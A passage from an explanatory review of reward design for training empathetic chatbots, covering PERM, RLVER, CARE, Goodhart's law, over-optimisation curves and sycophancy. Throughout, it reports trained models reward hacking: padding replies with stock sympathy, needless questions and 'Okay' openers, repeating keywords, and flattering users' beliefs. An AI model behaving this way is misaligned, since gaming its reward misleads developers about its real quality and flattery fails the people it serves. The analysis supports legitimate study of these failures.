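A low value lowers a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average, so adding more warmth can't make up for a misreading. If a reply scores 1 for both expression and reception but rests on a misreading that scores 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.75 and the harmonic mean is 0.5.

A fourth grade, from a bystander's perspective, covers clarity, accuracy and the absence of repetition or flattery, and can only lower the reward. Wang and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.5, so a bystander grade of 0.6, which is 0.4 short of perfect, would cut the reward in the example from 0.5 to 0.3. Very long replies receive a small further deduction.

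On EQ-Bench3, PERM scored 66.6, compared with 62.3 for the same model trained with a leading general-purpose scalar reward model and 61.8 for RLVER. The table shows the results of removing one grade at a time.

| Reward | Overall score | Warmth (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PERM | 66.6 | 12.7 |
| Without resonation | 62.3 | 11.8 |
| Without expression | 66.2 | 12.1 |
| Without reception | 65.6 | 11.7 |
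| Without the bystander | 64.9 | 13.1 |

Grading the analysis mattered most, although the user never sees it. Expression made almost no difference to the total, possibly because a reply that seems likely to comfort the person usually also expresses understanding, so reception already measures much of the same thing. Removing the bystander raised warmth but lowered the overall score. Wang and colleagues describe the replies as ingratiating when the bystander had little or no weight.

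The same small language model gives all four grades, and no seeker takes part. The reception grade, which is meant to represent the seeker's perspective, is the model's guess about a person who exists only as a short description. It therefore doesn't resolve the complaint that outsiders grade other people's conversations.

Sixty-eight people compared PERM's replies with those of two other versions of the model. They were also reading scenarios rather than describing their own troubles.

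| Question and scenarios | Preferred PERM to the original model | Preferred PERM to the scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, EmpatheticDialogues | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Empathy, EQ-Bench3 | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| Better handling of the situation, EmpatheticDialogues | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| Better handling of the situation, EQ-Bench3 | above 50% | 72.2% |

PERM's abstract reports a 70 per cent preference, but on empathy alone the figures range from 50 to 69 per cent. The margins of error are about 10 percentage points either way. On EmpatheticDialogues, the dataset PERM was trained on, people found its replies no more empathetic than those of a model trained on a general-purpose reward. The study still supports the method overall, because people preferred PERM to the original model and it also scored higher on the benchmark.

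### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) retested several of these methods on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, with newer language models as judges. They were promoting a rival method, CARE, so they had no incentive to overstate the other methods' results. The table gives their results with two of the three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, in that order.

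| Training | Simulated users (Sentient Benchmark) | EQ-Bench3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 / 31.9 | 42.5 / 32.1 |
| PERM | 9.6 / 27.3 | 49.1 / 34.9 |
| Kardia-R1 | 25.5 / 63.5 | 28.8 / 24.2 |
| RLVER | 46.5 / 65.0 | 44.2 / 32.0 |
| RLVER with CARE's reward | 91.4 / 96.5 | 55.9 / 37.7 |

PERM improved scores on EQ-Bench3 but did almost nothing for conversations with simulated users, perhaps because it trains on single replies. RLVER shows the opposite pattern. Each reward mainly improved scores on the kind of test it resembles, as one would expect if neither made the model more empathetic in general.

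RLVER's gain was 66 points with the original judge, DeepSeek-V3, and 37, 46 and 33 points with the three new judges in the retest. At least half of the gain therefore remained with each of them. The comparison is rough because the untrained model's score also varied with the judge, from 8 to 32.

At every turn, CARE has a separate model write a new grading rubric for the conversation so far. The rubric assigns a weight to each of three kinds of support: understanding the person, responding to their feelings and helping them move forward. If someone about to have an anxiety attack first describes their fear and then asks what to do, the rubric could give most weight to feelings at first and to moving forward once they ask. A reply such as "Sit down and breathe out slowly" would then score well.

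The rubric writer learns from 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators compared. It earns a reward when a judge that follows its rubric scores the preferred reply higher. This combines the two approaches, since human choices shape the criteria and a language model applies them. CARE's scores vary widely with the judge. On EMPA, a third test, RLVER with CARE's reward scored 95.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. A smaller model from the DeepSeek family supplied the scores during training, so GPT-5.5's scores are probably more reliable.

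Other designs change what earns the reward. *MICA* (2026) rewards each turn for how far it moves a simulated user towards a calmer state. If the user's distance from that state falls from 30 to 24, the reply earns 6, even if the conversation had gone badly until then. This avoids a problem in RLVER, where a clumsy reply can earn credit because the conversation ended well. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one reward model to grade both the reasoning steps and the final reply, and gives repetitive replies less weight. *Kardia-R1* uses a fixed rubric that includes consistency with the user's personality.

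### Whose preferences the reward holds

Most of these rewards are based on the assumption that a better reply is better for everyone who might receive it. Suppose 70 per cent of people would prefer a warm reply to a message and 30 per cent a reserved one. A scalar reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score the warm reply higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either reply, the optimal policy with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 gives the warm one 98.6 per cent of the time. Nearly everyone who would prefer the reserved reply therefore gets the warm one, even though the reward model is accurate.

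Labelling can remove the minority's view even earlier. CARE used three annotators for each pair and kept the majority's choice, so if only one annotator found a reply intrusive, the data does not record that objection.

Zhang and colleagues pay more attention than most to differences in what users want from a reply. They point out that a reply may seem to overstep a boundary to an avoidant user but feel natural to a more expressive one. The same person may also enjoy enthusiasm in an ordinary week and want calm, practical help in a bad one. They don't trust users to describe their own needs accurately, and they expect annotators to substitute their own tastes for the user's. Their judge therefore uses the conversation to infer what the user wants before it compares the replies.

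That is better than applying one standard to everybody, but the reward then depends on Gemini's guesses about what people prefer, guided by principles the company wrote. In the exam example, the judge received little more than one sentence and a personality type, yet it labelled the student as wanting companionship rather than a solution. A student who wanted help with memorising could not have corrected that label.

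PERM's instructions may even encourage this overreach, because an analysis gets the top score for connecting an event to the person's identity, values or deepest needs. In one example, a mother named Emily writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The original model replies in the same happy tone, while the trained model calls such moments "a little bittersweet" and tells her she deserves this peace. Wang and colleagues present this as recognising the exhaustion behind her words. Some mothers would feel understood, but others would have meant only that the house was quiet and might resent the suggestion that they were worn out.

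## Over-optimisation, when the score rises and empathy does not

When WorldPM supplied the reward for Echo-N1, the replies ran to the maximum length, which was an obvious failure. A developer may miss the problem if the replies stay short and sensible while the score rises without any gain in empathy. Both are over-optimisation, because training continues after the replies have stopped improving.

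Over-optimisation happens over the course of a training run. A policy may game the score in some individual replies and still be improving overall.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, which here is the model before training. Among the base policy's own outputs, the proxy has to correlate positively with the true reward. After training on the proxy, the policy has to earn less true reward than the base policy did:

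$$\text{corr}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(\tilde{R}, R) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy reward, $R$ is the true reward, and $J(\pi, R)$ is the average true reward of the policy $\pi$.

One example comes from a traffic simulator. A designer who wants shorter commutes might reward self-driving cars for raising the average speed, because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes when humans drive. Cars trained this way blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still.

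The correlation can be very strong and still break. Suppose a model's replies to people in distress come in three kinds (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Share | Score | Real worth to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock consolation | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Names what the person feels | 39% | 4 | 3 |
| String of sympathetic phrases that ignores the message | 1% | 6 | 0 |

The score correlates with real worth at 0.91, which would look excellent in a validation study. The formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty gives these averages as the penalty weakens:

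| Penalty β | Average score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The average worth peaks at about 2.5 when β is around 1.25. At β = 1 the policy is therefore slightly over-optimised, but its readers are still better off than before training. By β = 0.5 they are worse off, and the policy meets the definition of reward hacking.

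Earlier definitions of a safe proxy were too strict to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues describe one that requires the proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling, which no realistic empathy score could do. Other researchers assumed that the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than a fixed amount, but real proxies can be very wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely shows.

The base policy may be too low a threshold. RLVER's untrained model did so badly with simulated users that a policy trained from it could game the score a good deal and still be an improvement. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would count this as reward hacking, because it treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias during training.

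### Overfitting, invalid scores and sycophancy

An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones scored by the same measure. The Echo-N1 judge that Zhang and colleagues rewarded only for correct verdicts seems to have overfitted, since its accuracy on new pairs fell. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that an over-optimised model does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the reward no longer matches what users want. Testing the policy on new conversations with the same scorer can therefore detect overfitting but not over-optimisation.

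A score may also have been invalid from the start. Laidlaw and colleagues give the extreme case of rewarding the exact opposite of what the designer wants. Training on such a score would certainly make things worse, but there was never a useful correlation to break. The developer therefore needs a different score rather than a shorter training run.

Sycophantic replies agree with or flatter users at their expense. Lambert lists sycophancy among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, along with self-doubt and too many apologies. But a model can be sycophantic before anyone trains it on an empathy score, and an over-optimised model can fail in other ways, as Echo-N1 did.

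### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, which grew out of a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four forms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise.

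Regressional Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal, for example because of noise. The replies with the highest scores are partly good and partly lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the effect when real quality $X$ and the scoring error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. For a reply with the score $s = X + Z$,

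$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If an empathy classifier's errors vary as much as the real differences between replies, a reply that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point better than the mean. A higher score still means a better reply on average.

Extremal Goodhart happens when training pushes replies outside the range in which the score was correlated with the quality it is meant to measure. A second sentence of sympathy usually improves a short forum reply, so a reward model may learn to give higher scores to more sympathy. A policy could then write twelve such sentences, which is too many for someone who feels an anxiety attack coming on.

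In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. A forum member who writes "I also have anxiety attacks" often understands the problem unusually well, because living with the attacks led them both to write the sentence and to understand the problem. Training a chatbot to write the same sentence doesn't give it that understanding.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone deliberately games the measure. For example, a company could train its chatbot against the published prompt of an empathy benchmark's judge to top the leaderboard. Gao and colleagues also use the term for a policy that actively manipulates its own scorer. They thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this, but warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

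### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy models on most of the labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

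They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy stays as it is, but it writes $n$ replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

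The gold reward is 0 at the start. The constant $a$ determines how fast it rises at first, and $b$ determines how soon it starts to fall. Both depend on the method and the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart mostly causes the fall, because regressional Goodhart alone could not make the gold reward decrease.

Take an invented reinforcement learning run with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, and suppose that the proxy score simply equals $d$. (In the experiments, proxy scores did eventually rise in a roughly straight line, although no simple formula fitted them well.)

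| $d$ | KL divergence | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| 35 | 1,225 | 35.0 | −2.3 |

The true reward peaks where its slope, $a - b - b \ln d$, is zero. That gives $\ln d = 0.7/0.3$, so $d$ is about 10.3 and the reward about 3.1. The reward returns to zero where $\ln d = 1/0.3$, at a $d$ of about 28. Between these points the policy is over-optimised but still better than the starting model, and it meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only past 28. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

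A run stopped early keeps most of the gain. At $d = 5$, it has 84 per cent of the gain it would have at the peak, with less than a quarter of the KL divergence.

The gold model limits what these curves can show about empathy. Gao and colleagues point out that people may choose replies that only appear to be what they want, and their experiment doesn't capture that error. In empathy training, the rater also usually isn't the person in distress.

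### Whether the pattern still holds

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) found the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

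More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that were an exact proportion and applied to empathy, a hundred times as many comparisons as the 2,800 behind CARE would raise the peak by only about a quarter. The study tested best-of-$n$ sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, without training any policies or collecting human labels.

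In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions. These included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that RLVER started from. A language model judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies re-graded the answers.

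Under the weak judge, the medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The three re-graders unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met early in the run, and 65 per cent by the end. Under the strong judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the end.

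This matters for empathy training because PERM's results are based on grades from GPT-4o-mini, the same judge that another policy learned to exploit. GPT-4o-mini may well be better at judging warmth than medical facts, so the same failure isn't certain.

Using a strong judge did not solve the problem either. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked the re-graders which answer was better overall, without the list of criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answer for 78 per cent of the medical questions. The trained model's answers were more complete but much less concise and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something. In EPITOME, all three components reward including something, and none takes points away. PERM's bystander grade can only lower the reward, so it looks like a sensible precaution.

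These results come from one run per configuration, and the re-graders are models too. Still, the results suggest that a better judge can delay the downturn, possibly past the end of the run, but can't make up for criteria that leave out what readers dislike.

A model can be over-optimised even when its KL divergence is small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. If that figure is an average per word, the divergence for a whole answer would be larger. Gao and colleagues had also warned that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially.

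### Must strong optimisation go wrong?

Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward is a model of human preferences. For an empathy score, the argument has three premises:

1. The score is imperfect.
2. Some bad replies get higher scores than good ones.
3. Training can reach those replies.

If all of them hold, enough training will replace good replies with bad ones.

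Empathy scores are imperfect, but random errors that are rarely extreme only make the gains smaller than they look. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm, but if huge errors are common enough compared with huge differences in quality, the highest scores can go with lower quality. A consistent bias towards one style of reply is also dangerous.

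EPITOME's classifier scored stock phrases as empathetic when Lee and colleagues inserted them into technical-support chats, so high-scoring bad replies do exist. How much they matter depends on which other replies score as highly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring replies. A proxy that ranked the best 10 per cent of replies correctly gave nearly ideal results at moderate KL divergence, even when it misgraded the rest.

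An EPITOME total can't exceed 6, so a reply that shows understanding of the person and one built from stock phrases can tie for the highest score. According to the formula for the best policy, replies with equal scores keep their relative proportions from the starting model. With a very weak penalty for departing from that model, the policy would write only top-scoring replies, in those proportions. Readers would be worse off only if these replies are worse on average than the starting model's replies overall. A developer can check this before training by having people rate the starting model's top-scoring replies alongside a random sample of its replies. Real training may not preserve the proportions, so a good result would be reassuring but not conclusive.

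Training does sometimes lead the policy to the bad replies. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept apologising until training collapsed. An empathy score could easily have the same flaw, because "I'm so sorry" often deserves a high score. But a policy won't necessarily exploit a flaw in its reward. PARTNER's reward would have given a high score to garbled text with enough empathy in it, and the policy still wrote fluently.

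The argument is also about strong optimisation, and a developer can choose to optimise less strongly. In the language model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 after training without a penalty, but rose slightly to 16.8 with the best KL penalty. The "true" reward was again the score from a larger reward model, which the team didn't train on directly because a policy could hack that model too.

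Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, provide evidence from human ratings. They took existing summaries, translations and stories, gave more weight to those with higher proxy scores, and measured how the average human rating changed. For small amounts of optimisation, they approximate the gain as

$$A\sqrt{\text{KL}} + B \cdot \text{KL}$$

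where $A$ measures how closely the proxy tracks the human ratings, and a negative $B$ means that the gain starts to level off. When GPT-4o scored the summaries, the human rating rose by an average of 0.07 points at a KL divergence of 0.10.

So modest optimisation can bring real gains, but these experiments cover only very modest optimisation. Even picking the better of two replies produces a KL divergence of about 0.19. In a small experiment that trained a policy, with a reward model used in place of people, the gain was only about half of what ideal reweighting would have given.

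### The missing curve for empathy

Nobody seems to have published a curve showing how human-rated empathy changes as training on an empathy score continues. The people who rated HappyBot and PERM compared finished models, and RLVER's learning curves come from the simulator that supplied its reward.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* also reports results at only one point in training. After 500 steps with PERM's method, a model's score on CounselBench, a test of counselling replies, rose from 3.59 to 3.92, with small losses on tests of factual knowledge and honesty. The improvement is probably real, but one result can't show whether the model was still getting better or had already passed its peak. In the worked case, the true reward is about 2 both at $d = 3$, before the peak, and at $d = 20$, after it.

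A developer could measure the curve fairly easily. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy every 20 steps. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount shifts its whole curve up, so this bias can't make one curve rise while the other falls. With empathy, however, both judges might overrate the same stock sympathy, and their curves would then rise together. People would still have to rate replies from several stages of training, preferably replies they had received after describing their own troubles.

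## Ways a reply can earn the score without the empathy

### Tricks seen in empathy and counselling training

The crudest way to raise an empathy score is to repeat words that the scorer associates with empathy. Law, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique*, ran into this while building a Mandarin chatbot at Imperial College London. The chatbot guides people through self-help exercises in which they imagine comforting themselves as a child. Law and colleagues trained a Chinese version of GPT-2 to rewrite its messages more empathetically, using PPO and a weighted sum of three rewards:

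- The empathy reward comes from a classifier that sorts rewritings into not, slightly and highly empathetic. The reward is its logit for "highly empathetic", which is the raw number it calculates before converting it to a probability.
- The fluency reward is 1 divided by the perplexity, minus a penalty for every repeated word except very common ones.
- The semantic reward is another classifier's logit for the message that the rewriting should convey.

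When Law and colleagues removed the repetition penalty, the model began repeating empathetic terms and keywords from the message. Two features of the reward probably explain this. A logit has no upper limit, so another sympathetic word could always add a little, whereas an EPITOME total stops at 6 and EmpRL's reward stops at 1. Perplexity also does little to discourage repetition, because repeated words are easy for a language model to predict.

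Restoring the penalty seems to have worked. In a five-day trial, 96 per cent of this chatbot's users found its replies fluent and natural, compared with 77 per cent for a version that learned by supervised training. Similar shares of users, 85 and 86 per cent respectively, called the two versions highly empathetic. The groups were small, though, and the researchers had already kept only high-scoring rewritings and inspected them by hand, so the trial doesn't show what the policy wrote before this selection. A penalty on repeated words also can't stop a policy from using three different sympathetic words instead of repeating one.

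Most scorers grade each reply separately, so a stock consolation that suits nearly everyone in distress can earn points every time, as RLVER's drift towards "I'm here for you" suggests. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier case of the problem, in which bots' language became more polite, cheerful and supportive after training on conversational rewards. Its list of supportive phrases includes "it will get better" and "I'm in the same boat".

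In *PEER*, Wang and colleagues noticed that their emotional-support model grew more repetitive late in training, so they divided each reply's reward by a factor that grows with its similarity to earlier messages in the conversation and to the other replies in its group. With this penalty at full strength, a reply identical to all of them would keep a quarter of its reward.

With the adjustment, the diversity score, which language models assigned, rose from 67.9 to 78.5 out of 100. The empathy score rose slightly, but the safety score fell from 96.3 to 91.6, possibly because safe replies to people in crisis often have to resemble one another, for example when they recommend the same kind of help. The published scores don't show the original decline in diversity. Diversity was 62.6 before reinforcement learning and 67.9 after it without the adjustment, so either diversity must have fallen late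 in training after a larger rise, or the score didn't capture the repetition that the team noticed.

The best-documented case of padding comes from the health company Sword Health. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model against a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward covers counselling in general, not only empathy. They also scored the counselling model on MindEval, in which language models play the patients and grade the conversations from 1 to 6. The reward kept rising throughout the 200 training steps, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37.

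The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 per cent. Many replies restated at length what the person had said, asked several questions at once, explained why an exercise works or reassured the person about a worry they hadn't raised. A language model had compiled a list of 20 such flaws, and by the end of training the average reply had more than four of them.

In one conversation, the counsellor asks what made the person smile today. The person answers that they met their wife after her dentist appointment and had ice cream. The trained model praises how they framed this, calls it a fond memory and asks, "What was she like on that first date?" It then asks whether they would prefer to talk about their family or something else. The reply contains praise, a restatement and two questions, but the first question wrongly refers to that day's ice cream as a first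 date.

The psychologists presumably preferred replies that reflected the person's words and asked a question, and the reward model seems to have learned to score replies higher the more they do of both. It also can't detect a habit that is harmless in any one reply, such as opening with "Okay".

Baldo and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they had the policy converse with a simulated patient for several turns, so that the reward model's input included the policy's earlier replies, but MindEval scores still fell.

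They also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the listed flaws. Its accuracy rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and the new policy went wrong in the same way. The team describes the new flaws as mostly different, but the new list again includes stacked questions and long restatements, as well as the opposite problem, one-word goodbyes such as "Night."

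The third remedy worked better. Every five steps, a language model checked a sample of replies for flaws in those the reward model scored highly, and could add one penalty to a list. A judge then deducted 0.5 from the reward for each listed flaw in a reply. The policy trained this way finished at 3.80 on MindEval. However, its replies still averaged nearly two flaws each, and "Okay" spread as before until a penalty specifically covered it, so the method penalises a trick only after it has spread.

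The penalties also improved the grades that two other language models gave the conversations. However, language models both identified the flaws and graded the results, with no ratings from people. The policy with penalties scored higher on every part of MindEval, with the largest gain, as one would expect, on the part that marks down repetitive and formulaic replies.

### The same tricks in nearby tasks

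Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. Another copy of the model judged each prediction against the person's real reply, giving up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including all the same information.

The reward doesn't measure empathy, but the tricks look familiar. The policy wrote very long replies, reaffirmed details both speakers already knew, asked needless clarifying questions, repeated recent turns word for word and put several alternative replies in brackets. Most of this makes sense as a way to earn the points for information. The policy has no access to the real reply, so a longer output is more likely to include what the person said.

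The judge's scores rose to about 1.8 out of 2 for a version that wrote out its thoughts first, and about 1.4 for one that replied directly. Two people then compared 100 replies from each version with the real replies, without knowing which was which. Neither trained version won any comparisons, while the untrained model won 36.5 per cent.

Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the policy found new ones. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use for training. That is encouraging, but the policy had trained only against the small judge, and tricks that suit one judge should work less well on almost any other. The result therefore doesn't show how well Opus would resist gaming if a policy trained against it. Before training, the small judge's ratings had correlated with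 those of Opus at above 0.5, but this agreement did little to prevent gaming.

A similar weakness appeared in a score that did not come from a language model. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an emotion-recognition system of the same name to name the emotions of people in videos, with no restriction on which words it used. The reward compared its words with those of human annotators and treated synonyms as one answer. Adding "unhappy" to "sad" therefore did not lower the reward, and adding "worried" might produce another match. The system began to list far more emotion words than it needed.

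Lian and colleagues tried three length penalties, which applied only when the system listed more words than the annotators had. The middle column shows how much of the reward remains when the annotators gave three words and the system gave six.

| Length penalty | Reward kept | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.39 |
| Mild | 61% | 68.05 |
| Medium | 50% | 67.79 |
| Strict | 25% | 67.60 |

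All three penalties ended the overlong lists and lowered the test score only slightly, though the strict one caused the reward to deteriorate. The test used the same kind of matching as the reward, so the surplus words may have earned some of the lost points. This remedy would be harder to apply to empathy, because a kind reply has no correct length, whereas the annotators' list gives a sensible target length for a set of emotion words.

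*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports another case, in a model that writes critiques of other models' answers. The first reward measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model wrote too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. A later reward also accounted for surplus points, but the model eventually began repeating identical critiques. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition before scoring.

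A score can also encourage a model to say goodbye and ask fewer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used a reward that predicted whether users would give a message a "love" reaction. People often react this way at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive the reaction. After training, the share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent in the most heavily optimised model, which also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers suggest raising the "love" score only while a separate helpfulness score stays high, but left this for later work.

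### Tricks that a three-part score invites

It is easy to predict that a policy would add too many questions to its replies to raise an EPITOME total, though there seems to be no published case of this. One sentence can earn the full 2 points for a component, and a question the person doesn't need loses no points. A reply that already has full marks for interpretation can therefore gain 4 more points by adding a sentence of warmth and a question.

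The total score limits padding, because a second question adds nothing once the first has earned full marks. A policy would therefore be more likely to put one sentence of each kind into every reply than to keep adding more. It might still add a second question, since that would score if the classifier missed the first. EmpRL's reply about Toys-R-Us is perhaps the closest example, although EmpRL rewarded matching a human reply.

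Suppose the person who is about to have an anxiety attack receives one of these replies:

- **Plain:** "This must be terrifying. Sit down if you can, and breathe out slowly."
- **Padded:** "I feel really sad for you. This must be terrifying. Are you feeling alone right now?"

| Component | Plain | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0 | 2 |
| Interpretations | 2 | 2 |
| Explorations | 0 | 2 |
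| Total | 2 | 6 |

Both replies express the same understanding in the same words. If GRPO sampled only these two replies, the mean score would be 4 and the standard deviation 2, so the padded reply would get an advantage of +1 and the plain one −1. Training would then make the plain reply less likely.

But someone close to panic might well prefer it, because it gives them one simple thing to do and doesn't require an answer. To answer the padded reply, they would have to type while struggling to breathe, and its question may remind them that they are alone. The padded reply also opens with a claim to feel sad, which a chatbot can't honestly make. Only "This must be terrifying" responds to what they wrote. The other two sentences would fit almost any unhappy message.

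Another person might want company more than instructions and like the question best. People who read a single padded reply may also like it, since raters gave language models' templated replies high marks for empathy. The appeal may wear off over a longer conversation. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) notes that repeating similar responses can seem to lack genuine empathy.

A length penalty would hardly help here, because the padded reply is only three words longer. Even if its score fell in proportion to the extra length, it would keep 4.9 of its 6 points. The reward would have to depend on whether the question was useful to this person, which is much harder to measure than whether the reply contains a question.

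Law and colleagues predicted another way to game the score, in which the model writes something highly empathetic that doesn't convey the intended message. For example, it might turn an invitation to try an exercise into pure sympathy. They added the semantic reward to prevent this, so their work doesn't show whether it would have happened otherwise. The policy could exploit the semantic reward too, because the keywords it repeated when there was no repetition penalty also raised that reward.

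The semantic classifier only had to recognise 45 basic messages. An open conversation has no fixed message to compare a reply with, so a policy can more easily comfort people with things that aren't true, including by agreeing with their false beliefs.

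## Empathy, agreement and accuracy

Suppose somebody writes to a chatbot, "I'm so hurt. My sister missed my birthday on purpose, so I'm not inviting her to my wedding." The message contains a feeling (hurt), a belief (that the sister meant to miss the birthday) and an action (not inviting her). The reply "You must feel so let down" acknowledges the feeling without endorsing the belief or the action. "She obviously meant it" endorses the belief, though the only evidence is one missed birthday. "You're right to leave her out" approves the action.

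A chatbot can approve of an action while disagreeing with what the person says about it. In an example from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a person says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you". They call this social sycophancy. A test that only checks for agreement with false statements would miss it.

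### What an empathy score rewards

A careful annotator using EPITOME would probably give these three replies the same total:

| Reply | Score | Endorses the belief | Approves the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You must feel so let down." | 2 | no | no |
| "You must feel so let down. She may have had another reason, so ask her before you decide." | 2 | no | no |
| "You must feel so let down. She obviously meant it, and you're right to leave her out." | 2 | yes | yes |

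The opening sentence earns the highest score for interpretation, and nothing after it expresses warmth or asks about the person's experience. EPITOME therefore gives a reply the same score whether it agrees with the person's belief or only acknowledges their feeling. If GRPO sampled only these replies, each would get an advantage of zero, and training wouldn't change how often the policy agrees with people.

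Of the two longer replies, RLVER's simulated user could favour the agreeing one if its script describes a person who wants to hear they are not at fault, or the questioning one if the person wants a critical analysis. GPT-4o-mini, which gives PERM's bystander grade, could mark the agreeing reply down for flattery, but it has only one side of the story and can't tell whether the sister meant it.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) use a language model to grade a whole conversation twice, once for sycophancy and once for how well the chatbot acknowledges what the person shared. Under their rules, calling the sister's absence deliberate would be sycophantic unless the person had better evidence. Ignoring the hurt, exaggerating it into trauma, or insisting that the sister come to the wedding would all count as poor acknowledgement.

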